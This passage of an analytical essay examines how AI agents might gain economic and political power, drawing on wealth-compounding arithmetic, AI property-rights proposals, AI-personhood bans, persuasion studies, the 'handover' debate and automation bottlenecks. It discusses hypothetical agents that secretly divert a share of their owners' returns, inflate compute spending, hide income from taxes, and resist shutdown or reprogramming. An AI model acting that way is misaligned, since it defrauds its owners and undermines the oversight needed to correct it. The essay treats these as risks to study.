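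Not everyone can buy the assets that replace their wages. A commenter noted that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. That has started to change, since Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. Restrictions on who can invest would also apply to most AI agents, so they favour the people allowed to invest rather than the agents.

Davidson takes misaligned agents more seriously. He imagines agents that don't seek power but aren't fully aligned, and are so useful that nobody can compete without them. In his most extreme version, they give their owners a tiny benefit and direct more than 99% of the value towards the agents' own goals. They could do this without wages or bank accounts, for example by buying more computing power than a task requires or favouring suppliers that run copies of them. One commenter warned that agents could blur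 the line between their own consumption and business expenses, a problem that already makes companies hard to tax.

To show that AI agents are winning economic power from humans, auditors would have to find spending that served neither the business's owner nor the company that sold the AI. High spending on AI isn't evidence of this. The Stockholm café's payments for its AI model, for example, went to a company with human shareholders.

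Agents could still save some of their income even if copying them drives down wages. Some companies earn more than their costs despite competition, invest the difference and gain a lasting advantage from their size. Davidson conceded that agents' wages probably wouldn't fall to their running costs, though he thought they might come close.

### How a small fortune could overtake a large one

AI agents that start with a small share of wealth could eventually own most of it if they save more of their income than humans do. Suppose agents hold 1% of all wealth, and everyone's wealth earns 30% a year. If the agents reinvest all their earnings and humans reinvest half, the agents' wealth grows 30% a year and human wealth grows 15%. Humans start with 99 times as much, so the agents overtake them after *t* years, where (1.30/1.15)^*t* = 99. This gives *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.30/1.15), or about 37 years.

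By then, human wealth has grown more than 170-fold. People could be delighted with their investments the whole time.

A 50% tax on the agents' returns prevents this. It cuts the agents' growth to 15%, the same as the humans', so they keep 1% of wealth indefinitely. There is no margin for error, however. At 40%, the tax only delays the agents until year 178. Other assumptions matter too:

| Change to the example | Years until agents overtake humans |
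|---|---|
| No change | 37 |
| Agents start with 0.01% of wealth | 75 |
| Agents lose a third of their returns to running costs | 108 |
| Everyone earns 5% instead of 30% | 191 |
| Humans reinvest 90% of their returns | 197 |
| 50% tax, but agents hide half their returns from it | 73 |
| Agents start with nothing but divert a thirtieth of human returns | 22 |

The size of the agents' initial fortune matters little, since making it a hundred times smaller only doubles the time they need. The difference in saving rates between agents and people matters much more, and agents may not save more. Someone with a billion dollars can easily reinvest 90% of the returns, while someone with a thousand may have to spend them all. The humans who keep pace would therefore mostly be those who are already rich, which supports Davidson's prediction of concentration.

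The example also assumes that humans and agents earn the same return, which is plausible if people can use equally good AI to invest, as Davidson expects. If the best investment agents use their best ideas only for their own investments, they will overtake humans sooner.

In the last row, agents own nothing at first, but each year they divert one percentage point of the 30% return on human wealth and reinvest it. Owners still earn 29%, so few would suspect anything. The agents become richer than the human owners in 22 years, sooner than if they had started with 1%, because they keep diverting more. A 50% tax on the returns from the diverted wealth would delay this to about 93 years, if tax inspectors could find that wealth. A tax on declared income therefore works much better against agents that own property openly than against agents that take it secretly.

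### How an AI agent could hold assets

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that AI systems are currently the property of the companies that create them. An agent can spend money from its owner's account, but it can't own the account. An agent could get around this through a company, because a company is a legal person that can own property and sign contracts in its own name.

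In principle, someone could found a company, write rules that commit it to follow an AI agent's decisions, transfer assets to it and then leave. If the company continued to exist without human members, the agent would control its wealth without needing to be a legal person. Company law is an obstacle. *How to Count AIs* notes that Delaware, for example, requires corporate directors to be human. But a human director who signs whatever the agent proposes, without exercising any judgement, might satisfy such a rule. Davidson would want a human to be the ultimate owner of any AI-run company unless there were strong evidence that its AI was deeply aligned.

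*How to Count AIs* proposes A-corps, which AIs would manage but identifiable humans would have to own. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, which its owner would give to an AI manager. The manager could then grant limited permissions to other agents. A contract or payment without the certificate would have no legal effect, so investigators could trace everything an A-corp did to a human owner.

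The proposal, by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, also relies on competition. Agents need money and computing power whatever their goals are, so a manager has a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. An A-corp that shares control with the wrong agents wastes its resources and goes bankrupt. The survivors should have coherent goals and respond sensibly to fines. But coherent goals aren't necessarily good. Competition would reward managers that are careful with resources, and some of these could be reluctant to pay dividends. Human ownership protects people's income only if owners can force a payout or take the certificate back.

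### Property rights as a safety measure

Salib and Goldstein would go further and let AI systems themselves own property, make contracts and sue for harm. They argue that this would protect humans, whether or not AI is conscious. They worry that a company will want to switch off or reprogram a capable AI whose goals differ from the company's, and that the AI will want to resist. They model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. In each cell below, the AI's payoff comes first.

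| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Humans and the AI would both prefer 3,000 each to 1,000 each, but neither can trust the other. A right not to be deleted might help by reducing what the AI loses by submitting. In one version, humans exploit an obedient AI, which gets 1,500 while they get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by attacking, and the humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

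This solution is fragile. If a one-sided attack is worth only 3,999 instead of 5,000, there isn't enough to give the AI more than 1,000 and leave humans more than 3,000. The AI also has reason to doubt the promise, because humans would gain by breaking it.

Trade is different because both sides benefit. Humans might provide computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment, and each deal would give both sides more reason to protect the next one. With the payoffs in the table, trade would have to add more than 2,000 to each side's payoff from peace to make peace better than a surprise attack. Even then, a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Property rights would therefore make peace possible but not guarantee it.

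Humans would also need to offer something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could keep a comparative advantage in some work even if AI became better at everything, because AI's time would be more valuable elsewhere. In Restrepo's model, human work also keeps some value, but its share of output shrinks towards zero. AI agents would then lose very little by giving up human labour, although they might still want the land and computing power that people own.

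Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) offer another reason for doubt in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*. In their model, humans and AI agents trade with a fixed amount of money, and money spent on someone else's products may not return to the buyer. With two traders, neither buys from the other unless doing so at least doubles the benefit it gets per dollar. With more traders, in some equilibria the most powerful agents bring weaker ones no benefit. Real economies can create money and new products, so this result is a warning about the gains from trade rather than a forecast.

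Property rights would also make it easier for AI agents to become rich. An agent that could legally keep its earnings could build up the 1% in the example above. But the state would know what the agent owned, and could tax that property or confiscate it as a punishment. Whether humans would be safer depends on how much agents would otherwise acquire in secret, which nobody knows.

Other proposals differ on how much control humans should keep. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and of the computing power it needs to exist. A government would then find it hard to confiscate that computing power, even from an agent that had broken the law. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that existing law already balances rights against each other, and that people could still lawfully switch off an AI with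 rights if they followed due process. The off-switch would leave humans with more power, but a court case might take too long in an emergency.

### Current law

Several US states have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho banned legal personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee has since done the same, and there have been similar bills in 12 states since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho's law also covers animals, inanimate objects and environmental entities, and AI was almost an afterthought. Recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin deal with AI directly and would bar it from things such as marrying, owning property or holding corporate office.

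In March 2026, Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill of this kind by 94 votes to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, told a local news site that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He also wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI. Some sponsors elsewhere gave religious reasons. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on the bills, found almost no organised opposition and little input from experts.

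The laws change little for now, because AI systems already had no legal rights. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising such rights later. In June 2026, The Regulatory Review found that none of the laws or bills had an expiry date or required a scientific review. It also reported that the Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, was challenging Utah's law in court, arguing that it violates the separation of powers.

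On the distribution of income, these bans support the first part of Davidson's objection, since an agent that can't own property can't legally keep what it earns. They do much less to limit AI agents' control of companies. AI Frontiers points out that the four laws don't settle whether an AI agent may run a corporation, which is itself a legal person. A company that a human owns on paper but an AI agent runs could therefore remain legal in all four states. The bans also don't help owners notice when an agent diverts a thirtieth of their profits.

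## How political power could pass to AI agents

Davidson claims that people will own the income from AI, but this depends on a state that protects their property and taxes AI companies on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people largely because the institutions need them. That argument applies to the state too, since a government that ruins its citizens also ruins its tax base, army and civil service.

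### What states need from people

Governments get much of their revenue from workers, so they benefit from paying for schools. According to Kulveit and colleagues, investment in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies two generations later. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government might gain more from a new power station than from a new school. That is still a long way off. In 2022, taxes on all companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country.

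Soldiers and police can limit a government's power by refusing an order to shoot. They also come from the population, so if a ruler mistreats that population, the army may join a revolt or let one succeed. A government with autonomous weapons could use force without relying on people who may have relatives among the protesters, and AI surveillance could help it stop a protest before it starts.

Officials apply the law with some discretion, and they can leak, object or delay. A ruler who replaces them with AI systems gets staff that take no bribes and build no rival power base. Citizens would welcome honest staff, but they would lose officials who quietly ignore cruel rules.

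Governments also need most people to pay taxes willingly, because forcing everyone to pay would be too expensive. If thirty AI companies supplied most of the revenue, the government would depend on their cooperation instead, and bargaining power would pass from individual taxpayers to those companies.

Oil states, which political scientists call rentier states, give some idea of what happens when a government does not need its people's work. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share resource wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's ruler did.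 AI-run security forces would weaken that threat.

Norway is a more hopeful example. It has an oil fund worth over $1.7 trillion and is still a strong democracy, but it already had honest officials and working courts when it found oil. Countries that have strong institutions before they receive income from AI may therefore cope much better than countries that try to build them afterwards. However, Norway has always relied on human judges, police and civil servants, so its experience doesn't show what happens when a state stops needing people for these jobs.

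If a president replaces an army with obedient drones, the president gains power, not the drones. Davidson's post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states could lose their incentive to serve citizens, a problem that some call the "intelligence curse", but expects the power to go to a small number of capital owners, business executives and government officials. AI agents would gain that power only if these people lost control too.

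### How money and policy reinforce each other

Corporate lobbying could keep a democratic state from correcting an economy that had stopped serving people. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that replace people with AI to lobby governments. If that lobbying won lower taxes or weaker labour laws, the companies, or the agents running them, could spend some of the resulting profits on more lobbying. The tobacco industry, for example, used its profits for decades to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

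How far this goes depends on the return on political spending. Suppose an industry spends 2% of any extra profit on politics, and each dollar wins policies worth another $10 in profit. An extra $100 of profit then leads to another $20, which leads to another $4, and so on, for a total of $125. If each political dollar won $40 in profit, the total would be $500. At $50 or more, the total would grow without limit. In reality, returns fall as the easiest favours run out, and opponents spend money too. AI could raise the returns by making lobbying and persuasion cheaper.

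Taxing AI companies and giving the money to people, the obvious remedy, has a political drawback. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens who live on state payments have lost their economic influence over the state, and the state has gained economic influence over them. A government could punish a critic by stopping a payment. Confiscating shares the critic already owned would be somewhat harder, so the form of redistribution matters as well as the amount.

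### Advice that officials can't judge

Politicians may come to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Ministers would still sign every law, and elections would take place as usual. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI-driven decisions may be too complex for people to review, so an oversight board would need yet more AI to understand what it is overseeing. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the historian Yuval Noah Harari's biggest worry is that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

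Albania went further than most countries in giving AI political power, at least in name. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI assistant from the government's online services portal, as a minister who would make public procurement free of corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human kept the legal authority. Three months later, prosecutors had the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. An AI system offers little protection against corruption if the people who configure it are corrupt.

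Diella is therefore weak evidence that AI agents are gaining office. Rama's plan to give members of parliament AI assistants is more relevant to the danger of unexamined advice. In October 2025 he announced 83 assistants, one for each of his party's members, which would follow debates and suggest responses. If members repeated the suggestions, the words would still appear in the parliamentary record as their own.

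Davidson thinks giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests could solve many such problems. An opposition member could have one model look for flaws in a bill that another model had drafted. This would help a lot if the models were truthful and made different mistakes. If both came from the same company, or had learned the same bias, their agreement would be little evidence that the bill was sound.

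### Persuasion and campaign money

AI systems can also affect politics by persuading voters. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot that argued for a candidate in a real election. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, a larger effect than researchers had measured for typical campaign advertisements. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effect was about 10 points.

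*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, with almost 77,000 participants. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

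These experiments probably overstate how easily a chatbot could swing an election. Participants had agreed to discuss politics with one, while most voters can close the window. A shift of four points on a scale of support also changes far fewer than 4% of votes, since many people move without crossing to the other side. However, the models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may be more persuasive. In both studies, researchers chose what the AI argued for, so the results show that AI can give power to whoever instructs it, but not that AI agents can win influence for themselves.

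Campaign spending also benefits human owners first. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 US elections. It opposes most state regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safety rules. AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, had projected $10.8 billion in total advertising for these elections, so even the $125 million was equal to only about 1% of that. A group can still have a lot of influence by spending heavily in a few races, and politicians elsewhere may avoid positions that would make them targets.

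AI companies already spend profits on politics, as the feedback argument predicts, but they fund both sides of the dispute. AI agents would gain power this way only if they chose which causes to support. A company would give an agent much of that choice if it let the agent run its lobbying and checked only whether profits rose.

### Handing over authority by choice

AI systems could gain political power without outmanoeuvring anyone if people chose to be governed by them. This idea, called "handoverism", became the subject of a public dispute in November 2026. Much of the attention came from *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an essay by the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo. It describes a conversation with someone who was building AI at one of the big laboratories. He expected an AI to rule humanity permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he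 saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and he was more afraid that everyone would die.

The blogger Scott Alexander had defended handover a month before. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. Handoverists put human interests first, but think that aligned AI systems in positions of control may serve them best. Alexander describes five versions of handover. In the one he calls "God", people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned, then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo gets the impression that Alexander favours this version.

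Teslo guesses, from conversations rather than a survey, that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some form of the view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. Her main objections are that she doesn't see what democracy would mean under such an AI, at what point most of humanity would have consented to it, or how anyone could prove that it was benevolent.

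Supporters compare governing to driving. They argue that once self-driving cars are statistically safer than human drivers, people should drive much less or stop altogether (reported in Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). The comparison fits some decisions better than others. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, and a city that regrets allowing the cars can ban them. But voters disagree about what a government should achieve, so no statistic like a crash rate can settle whether an AI governs better.

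Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake *not* to hand control to aligned AI, since humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. This is plausible if people can overrule the AI, because handing over control would then be much like electing a government that has to face the voters again. In the "God" version, people would give up the ability to make later corrections based on one judgement, made when they understand the AI least. They couldn't take power back if they were wrong about its alignment, and they would lose little by keeping a way to do so if they were right.

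In public, leaders of AI companies mostly reject handing power over to AI. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, criticised what he called the industry's "silent consensus" in an October lecture at Harvard, which he published the next month as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). The Harvard Crimson quotes him as saying that people in the industry share an intuition that a handover is inevitable, even though they don't agree that it is good (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Meta's Alexandr Wang also opposed it.

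Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. He had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Amodei answered on the day of the report that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that readers could reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit.

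According to Castro, Amodei distinguishes between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as designing a cancer drug. The distinction is less clear for a national budget than for a drug, because a government could delegate the budget's forecasts, drafts and legal checks to AI one by one without ever deciding to be governed by it.

Public statements are also weak evidence of what companies will do. Handover is unpopular, the companies compete for customers, and Amodei accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that most AI companies know handover is a bad solution but don't have a better one. As an alternative, the researcher Boaz Barak would use AI monitoring to keep humans in control and keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. His plan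 would require a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to impose one. Not building superintelligent AI is the only alternative Mowshowitz considers no worse than handover.

### Why leaders might keep their power

By law, people still cast the votes, hold the offices and command the armed forces. Davidson therefore asks how the people at the top would lose their power. A few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If alignment is solved, each of them can ask a truthful, superintelligent assistant whether they will lose power under their current policy. They would have strong reason to avoid that, and there are few enough of them to negotiate with one another.

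Davidson adds that a gradual process gives people time to notice problems and respond. He also imagines a worst case in which leaders shelter in bunkers while their AI delegates compete, then come out to control whatever the delegates have won, but this is reassuring only if the delegates hand it over.

To make the opposing argument as strong as possible, Davidson describes a world where about 20 leading companies build AI models and hundreds of others adapt them. Many people come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down future risks. Those who want the truth deploy less AI and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. They may also change their beliefs to justify using the same systems as everyone else. A political leader could then have access to truthful advice but win no votes by following it.

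Even if Davidson is right about leaders, his argument applies to only a tiny number of people. Most citizens already have no say over military deployments or the training of AI models, and they could lose their remaining influence while every president and chief executive kept theirs. His argument is a strong reason to doubt that AI agents will win political power from *all* humans, but little reason to think that ordinary voters will keep any.

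### Does rivalry leave states a choice?

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to override such caution. A country that relies on humans for defence, economic planning or regulation could fall behind one that gives more power to AI. Even Amodei, who rejects government by AI, said in February 2026 that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first.

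Davidson replies that rival leaders face the same choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. To illustrate this, we can apply the payoffs that Salib and Goldstein used for humans and AI to two states. In each round, each state gets 3,000 if both keep humans in charge of military decisions, and 1,000 if both delegate to AI. If only one delegates, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Suppose each state keeps humans in charge until it discovers that the other has delegated, then delegates permanently.

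Secret delegation gives a state 5,000 per round until its rival finds out, after *k* rounds. By then there is some chance, *q*, that its lead has become unbeatable, in which case it keeps getting 5,000. Otherwise it gets 1,000 from then on. If leaders give each round 90% of the weight of the one before, keeping humans in charge is the better choice as long as:

0.9^*k* × (1 − *q*) ≥ ½

| Rounds before the rival finds out | Highest chance of an unbeatable lead at which restraint still pays |
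|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 6 | 6% |
| 7 | restraint never pays |

Rivalry doesn't make delegation inevitable, because two states that can quickly detect cheating have good reason to hold back, even if there is a substantial risk that a cheater would win outright. But restraint breaks down if cheating stays hidden for long. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but a software update that lets a drone fire without approval looks like any other update. Inspectors would need access to military code, which states are very reluctant to give. Davidson hopes AI will help rivals coordinate, and a trusted system that could check the code without revealing it would help considerably.

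The example also assumes that leaders prefer mutual restraint to mutual delegation. If both leaders expect AI to command their forces better and still obey orders, they may prefer to delegate, and a treaty would not stop them.

The United States and China have said they want to keep humans in control. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In its account of the talks, China said the countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026).

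These statements support Davidson's view that leaders see the danger to their own authority and can discuss it with a rival. They don't show that either state has given up a military advantage. After a summit in September, the US had also announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel could help each side tell an accident from an attack, but it relies on what the other side chooses to report.

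Bessent's wording would also allow a lot of delegation to AI. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target an AI system selected is "involved" in the decision. To keep humans in control, an agreement would have to specify which decisions need approval, how much time and information the officer gets, and whether the weapon stays idle if nobody answers.

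## How far human limits set the pace

An officer who must approve every target slows a weapon down, and people slow down many other processes that AI could otherwise finish in minutes. Some researchers expect habits, organisations and laws to limit AI's effects on society for decades, which would give people time to respond. But competitors gain most by removing the human step that delays everything else.

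### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet, and describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates three processes that run at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies turn the methods into products. People and organisations then adopt the products, which means changing how they work. Narayanan's slides of the same title give examples of what slows each stage. A model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different, so somebody still has to build a reliable product for it. Factories gained little from electricity until their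 owners reorganised them around it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it was used in at most 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old and predate today's agents.

The essay also claims that power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence. In an interview quoted in *AI Normal Technology* (irvingwb, 2025), Narayanan said that power depends on both the AI system and its environment, and that the environment "is something that we control". At Andon Market, for example, Luna can order stock because its owners gave it money and a lease. A far more intelligent model without a bank account would have less power over the shop.

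But people change an AI agent's environment whenever they delegate something to it. Narayanan concludes that they should be careful about how much control they give it. If the competitive argument is right, many won't be careful, because their rivals aren't.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, expect these limits to remain even if AI becomes much better, because many of them lie outside the AI system and it can't overcome them by improving its own design. Doctors, for example, face malpractice suits, professional codes and rules on medical devices, however good the software is. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous cost of keeping it. In a footnote, they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates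 AI research.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation called STABL and restated the view. They still think that human and organisational change will limit the pace of change more than AI's capabilities will. Several things are different, though:

- The 2025 essay expected transformative effects to take decades. The four theses of the new statement contain no timescale.
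- Recursive self-improvement barely featured in the essay. Measuring progress towards it is now the first item on their research agenda. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written, and they plan to repeat the tests with better models.
- The essay argued that people could stay in control without drastic policies. The new statement says that adapting to advanced AI will require dramatic institutional change.
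- They now criticise people who point to a bottleneck and stop there. If clinical trials delay new drugs, they want to know how to make the trials faster.

The last change matters most for the question of power. Even researchers who emphasise human limits want to remove some of them, and they count resistance to self-driving cars and bans on AI legal advice as obstacles to progress. Society may therefore choose to remove many of these limits, for good reasons, before any agent has to get around them.

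In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic who writes as oliviahelens objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions and only weak evidence about what AI will eventually do. After the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted contests between teams of one human and one computer, and argued for years that such teams beat the strongest computers. By about 2013, the human no longer helped. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the chess example, but they think most work isn't like chess, where a machine's speed at calculation matters so much.

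### The arithmetic of a human step

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 80 days' worth of the steps 100 times faster. Those steps now take 0.8 days. People do the rest as before, in 20 days, so the project takes 20.8 days and runs only 4.8 times faster. If a share *h* of the original work stays with people and AI does the rest *k* times faster, the whole speeds up by:

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

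Even infinitely fast AI can't speed up this project more than fivefold, because the 20 days of human work remain. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and it is the simplest reason to think that people limit what AI can achieve.

By the same formula, a rival that leaves people only two of the original 100 days of work would finish the project in just under three days, about 34 times faster.

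| Speed of the AI steps | Speed-up with 20% human work | Speed-up with 2% human work | Advantage of the second firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.2 times |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 8.5 | 2.4 times |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 34 | 7 times |
| 1,000 times | 5.0 | 48 | 9.6 times |

When AI is only twice as fast as people, a firm gains little by removing them, and keeping human checks slows it only modestly. When AI is 100 times as fast, further improvements add almost nothing for a firm that keeps 20% of the work human, while a firm that cuts this share to 2% gets seven times as much done as one that doesn't. The pressure to remove people therefore grows as AI improves, because the human work takes up more of the total time.

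The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the human steps take as long as before. The human steps may take longer, because faster AI produces more for people to read. The formula also leaves out mistakes, which people are often there to catch.

Software offers the best test so far. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every type of tool, including agents that work alone, recorded 180% more code changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (finished versions for users).

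By a rough calculation, if writing code became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, a 30% increase in releases would mean that the other steps had originally taken about 64% of the time. These steps include reviewing code, deciding what to build and preparing a release.

Even the extra releases may not reach users. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps had grown on four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. Either way, users' attention is limited, and developers can't change that by writing code faster.

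### Weak links across an economy

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) illustrates it with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold. The weakest part decided the outcome, however good the others were. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet income per person in the United States has kept growing at about 2% a year.

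Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn this into a formula. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output then grows by a factor of:

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is one half, free and unlimited software would raise GDP by only about 2%. At the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, infinite productivity in cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise output by less than a fifth. The result depends heavily on σ, since at 0.75 output would more than triple. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI output and human effort in software development, which supports a low figure, but only for one industry.

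These models also bear directly on whether a bottleneck makes people powerful. Jones and Tonetti simulate three long-run outcomes:

| Tasks that only people can do | Owners' share of income in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| A share that shrinks forever but never reaches zero | about 37% |
| A fixed 3% | 0% |

If people permanently keep 3% of essential tasks, they end up with nearly all the income, because machines make everything else so abundant that it costs almost nothing and people spend their money on what remains scarce. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, labour's share of income falls towards zero, because enough computing power can replicate any worker and human work is therefore never truly scarce. The disagreement is about whether there is any essential task that machines will never be able to do, whatever the price.

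We won't be able to answer that question from growth figures soon. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, simulated growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and the three outcomes look the same for the next 75 years. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks still need people. The infinite income isn't a literal forecast, but it shows how much growth depends on whether the last few tasks still need people.

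The historical data behind these simulations are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated and when, and they call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's figure, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines have improved than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Other economists think bottlenecks matter less. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out that even if regulation or a taste for human work keeps large parts of the economy from being automated, output could rise enormously before it hits those limits. An agent or its owner could become very rich during such a rise.

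Weak links also slow down AI's benefits more than they protect people from its harms. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damaging one link can be enough to break a chain. An AI system needs trials and the cooperation of laboratories, regulators and doctors to cure a disease, but it may need only one software flaw to disrupt a bank.

### Checking as the scarce input

If AI does most of the work, people will often be left to check it. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that this checking will limit growth. Automating a task keeps getting cheaper as computing does, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because people can read and think only so fast and need years of experience to judge well. Early AI products did best where a user could judge the result in seconds, as with a picture or a short piece of code.

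The danger comes from tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, such as a long project whose flaws appear only years later. A firm that uses AI for these tasks keeps the profit, while others bear much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect firms to deploy unverified systems even though this leaves society worse off.

A mid-sized software company shows how quickly this can happen. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they merged with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers. Pull requests per developer rose from about 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the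 same months, and they attribute a rise of roughly 46% to AI. The rest of the increase may also come from AI, but their method can't separate it from the effects of other changes at the company.

The number of people reviewing code grew much more slowly than the amount of code, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company mostly responded by automating the reviews:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
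|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
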